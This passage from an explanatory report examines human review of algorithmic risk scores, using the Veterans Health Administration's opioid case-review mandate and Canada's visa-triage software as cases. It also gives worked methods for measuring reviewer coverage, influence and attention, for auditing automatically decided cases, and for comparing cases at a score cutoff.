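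The requirement appears to have harmed patients newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder. Auty, Barr and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of a Veterans Health Administration mandate to case review patients*, studied 28,251 patients who received this diagnosis during the trial. Their odds of dying within 90 days were 74% higher at centres using the lower cutoff (plausible range 6% to 187%). Rastegar, a physician who commented on the study, suggests that doctors may have stopped or reduced opioids too quickly, and that these patients may have had too little support.

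The odds of death were nearly six times as high among patients who had an opioid prescription before the diagnosis but none in the 90 days after it. This fits Rastegar's explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers had not planned the analysis and a patient who died soon after diagnosis had little chance to receive another prescription.

VHA also tested whether pressure would increase reviews. It warned a randomly chosen half of its centres that they would receive extra help and oversight if they completed fewer than 97% of the required reviews. In *Randomized Policy Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool*, Minegishi, Garrido and colleagues (2022) found that patients at the warned centres were less likely to be reviewed than patients at the other centres. The warning had no detectable effect on deaths or serious adverse events.

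### Reserved places and cases nobody has raised

Reserving places for staff referrals, as the Wisconsin health system planned to do, may leave some places empty or give them to people who benefit less than the next patient in line by score. An institution could release unused places after a month, and adjust the reserved share by comparing how much the last patients admitted by each route benefited. Comparing average benefits would be misleading, because the highest scorers may benefit greatly while those just above the cutoff gain very little.

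Reserved places help only if staff think of people to refer. In the VHA trial, clinicians could see patients below the cutoff on the dashboard, but reviewed only 4.2% of them when nobody required it. A hospital could ask each doctor to review a full patient list once a year, as the German doctors did. It could also prompt doctors about a few randomly chosen low scorers each month. Most prompts would not lead to a referral, but they would show how many suitable patients the score was missing.

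The people being scored can raise their own cases too, if they understand what went wrong. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, analysed online discussions among applicants for Canadian visas. One applicant described a friend who only wanted a layover of about four hours in Canada. An officer refused him because his finances were "insufficient to support the stated purpose of travel", although he had reported C$1,500 for the stay. His friends could only guess how much would have been enough. A more specific reason would have told him what to correct, but it would also help dishonest applicants, which is one reason IRCC keeps its sorting rules secret.

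### What Canadian officers see

IRCC has used software to sort visitor visa applications from China and India since 2018, and from all other countries since January 2022, according to its *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*. Rules written by experienced officers first pick out complex applications, and the software then sorts the rest into three levels of complexity.

Canada's software for temporary resident visa applications can approve eligibility in routine cases, such as some applications from people approved to visit Canada in the past 10 years. An officer then checks for security and criminal concerns, can overturn the eligibility approval, and makes the final decision. For all other applications, an officer assesses eligibility as well. The software can't refuse anyone or recommend refusal. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications*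 (2022) reports that routine applications can get through the eligibility stage 87% faster, but doesn't report whether officers now spend longer on the complex ones.

The published impact assessment for this system, which Das and colleagues examined, states that officers will not know the sorting rules or receive information about the software's analysis. IRCC made the opposite choice for work permit applications from people already in Canada. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) describes a spreadsheet that shows officers the sorting result for every application. IRCC trains officers not to let the result influence them, and their manual says the sorting groups give no guidance on an applicant's risk.

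Training may not be enough. In the deferral experiment, clinicians missed more treatments even though they had confirmed that a deferral did not indicate an opinion either way. But withholding the result doesn't hide it completely. A visa officer who receives an application with eligibility already approved can tell that the software classified it as routine, and an officer who has to assess eligibility herself can guess that it did not.

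Withholding the analysis also has a drawback, since an officer may waste time looking for a discrepancy that the software has already found. One compromise is to show her the relevant fact, such as a missing document, without the complexity level. IRCC could test the effect of showing the level by giving it to a random half of officers and comparing the two groups' refusal rates for similar applications.

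IRCC's public statements show why institutions should measure human involvement separately for each question a case raises. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports IRCC's position that its tools do not make or alter decisions, but IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists the visitor visa tool under "Automated decision making". The two statements are compatible only if "decision" in the first means the final decision. An officer sees every visitor visa application, so coverage is 100% for the final decision, but it is lower for eligibility because no officer has to assess it in routine cases. Software alone approves some applications for electronic travel authorisations, a lighter form of entry permission.

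### Measuring human judgement from logs

An institution can calculate coverage, influence and attention if its case system records who opened each case, when and for how long, what they decided, and what outcome the score alone would have produced.

Suppose an agency handles 10,000 applications in a month. Software settles 8,000 and sends 2,000 to staff, who open 1,900 and approve the other 100 in a batch without reading them. Staff also open 50 of the cases the software settled, because someone raises them while the result can still be changed. Staff change the outcome in 240 of the cases sent to them and 30 of those raised. They spend 195 hours in total on the cases they open.

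| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1,950 cases opened ÷ 10,000 | 19.5% |
| Influence | 270 outcomes changed ÷ 10,000 | 2.7% |
| Attention | 195 hours ÷ 1,950 cases opened | 6 minutes per case |

If the agency counted every case sent to staff as reviewed, it would miss the 100 that nobody read. An average review time can hide very short reviews, so the agency should also report how many took only a few seconds. The log may still overstate the time spent reviewing, because a file can stay open while the reviewer does something else.

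An officer's influence on outcomes is hard to measure when software can only approve a case or pass it to an officer. If an agency counts every case passed on as a refusal by the software, every approval by an officer will count as a changed outcome. This would greatly exaggerate officers' influence at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), which says that officers approve most of the applications one of its tools passes on. An agency could instead have the software record a predicted outcome for every case, without showing it to the officer.

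These measures don't show whether reviewers are right. Lonkar recommends also recording how often they correct the software's errors, accept its errors, change its correct answers, disagree with one another and leave cases unresolved. To do this, the agency needs a sample of cases for which it has established the right answer. Suppose a panel re-examines 200 reviewed cases and finds that the software was wrong in 40. The reviewers had corrected 26 of those errors and accepted 14, and had changed 8 of the 160 correct answers. They therefore reduced the number of errors from 40 to 22, but missed 35% of the software's errors.

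### Auditing the automatic band

An institution can check the automatic band by mixing a random sample of its cases into reviewers' ordinary work, hiding both the score and the fact that the software has already decided those cases. Reviewers who know which cases belong to the audit may check them unusually carefully or simply agree with the software.

Suppose the institution audits 500 cases and finds 10 errors. The estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 4%. If the automatic band contains 40,000 cases, it probably includes between 400 and 1,600 errors. At 10 minutes per case, the audit takes about 83 hours.

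The 10 errors need confirmation, because reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly disagree with 2% of correct decisions, they will report about 10 errors in 500 cases even when the software has made none. A second reviewer or a panel should settle each disagreement. If the first reviewer and the software make the same error, it will go unnoticed unless the second reviewer or panel also checks some cases where the two agreed.

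The institution should decide in advance what error rate it will accept. Lonkar argues that the upper end of the plausible range, not the estimate itself, should fall below that limit. With a limit of 3%, 10 errors in 500 would fail, because the true rate could easily be above 3%. The same test applies if the audit finds no errors. After n cases without an error, the 95% upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

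which is about 0.6% for 500 cases. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 2,995 cases without a single error. The calculation assumes that errors occur independently, so an institution needs a larger sample if many cases come from the same clinic or use the same form.

An overall audit can also miss a problem that affects a small group. If the group makes up a tenth of the automatic band, a sample of 500 will include only about 50 of its members. If one of those 50 cases is an error, the group's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 11%. The institution can audit extra cases from the group, then give each of that group's cases less weight when it calculates the overall rate.

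IRCC already sends a percentage of the visitor visa applications that its software would have approved to officers for full review, though it doesn't publish the percentage in its account of the system. For work permits, it monitors whether officers reach the same eligibility decisions as the software. This check would be weak if officers could see the sorting result, since that alone might lead some to agree with it. Even a blind comparison wouldn't reveal a bias that officers share with the software.

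### Comparing cases at the cutoff

An audit estimates how often the software is wrong, but doesn't show what difference a review makes to the person concerned. An institution can estimate that difference with a regression discontinuity at the cutoff.

Suppose staff review 10% of patients just below a cutoff and 60% of those just above it. Later, 8% of the patients below the cutoff come to harm, compared with 6.5% of those above. The cutoff increases reviews by 50 percentage points and reduces harm by 1.5 points, so each additional review reduces the patient's risk by about 3 points (1.5 ÷ 0.5).

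That calculation is valid only if crossing the cutoff affects patients solely through the review. A warning label that appears at the same score would break this condition, as it may have done at VHA. Staff would also break it if they adjusted a patient's data to move her across the cutoff. The comparison also needs many cases close to the cutoff.

An institution that plans to move its cutoff can learn more by changing it at randomly chosen sites first, as VHA did. The results then cover everyone between the old and new cutoffs, including people some distance from either. This adds little burden if every site will eventually switch, but patients at the first sites are exposed to any harm earlier, so the institution should check their outcomes before extending the change.
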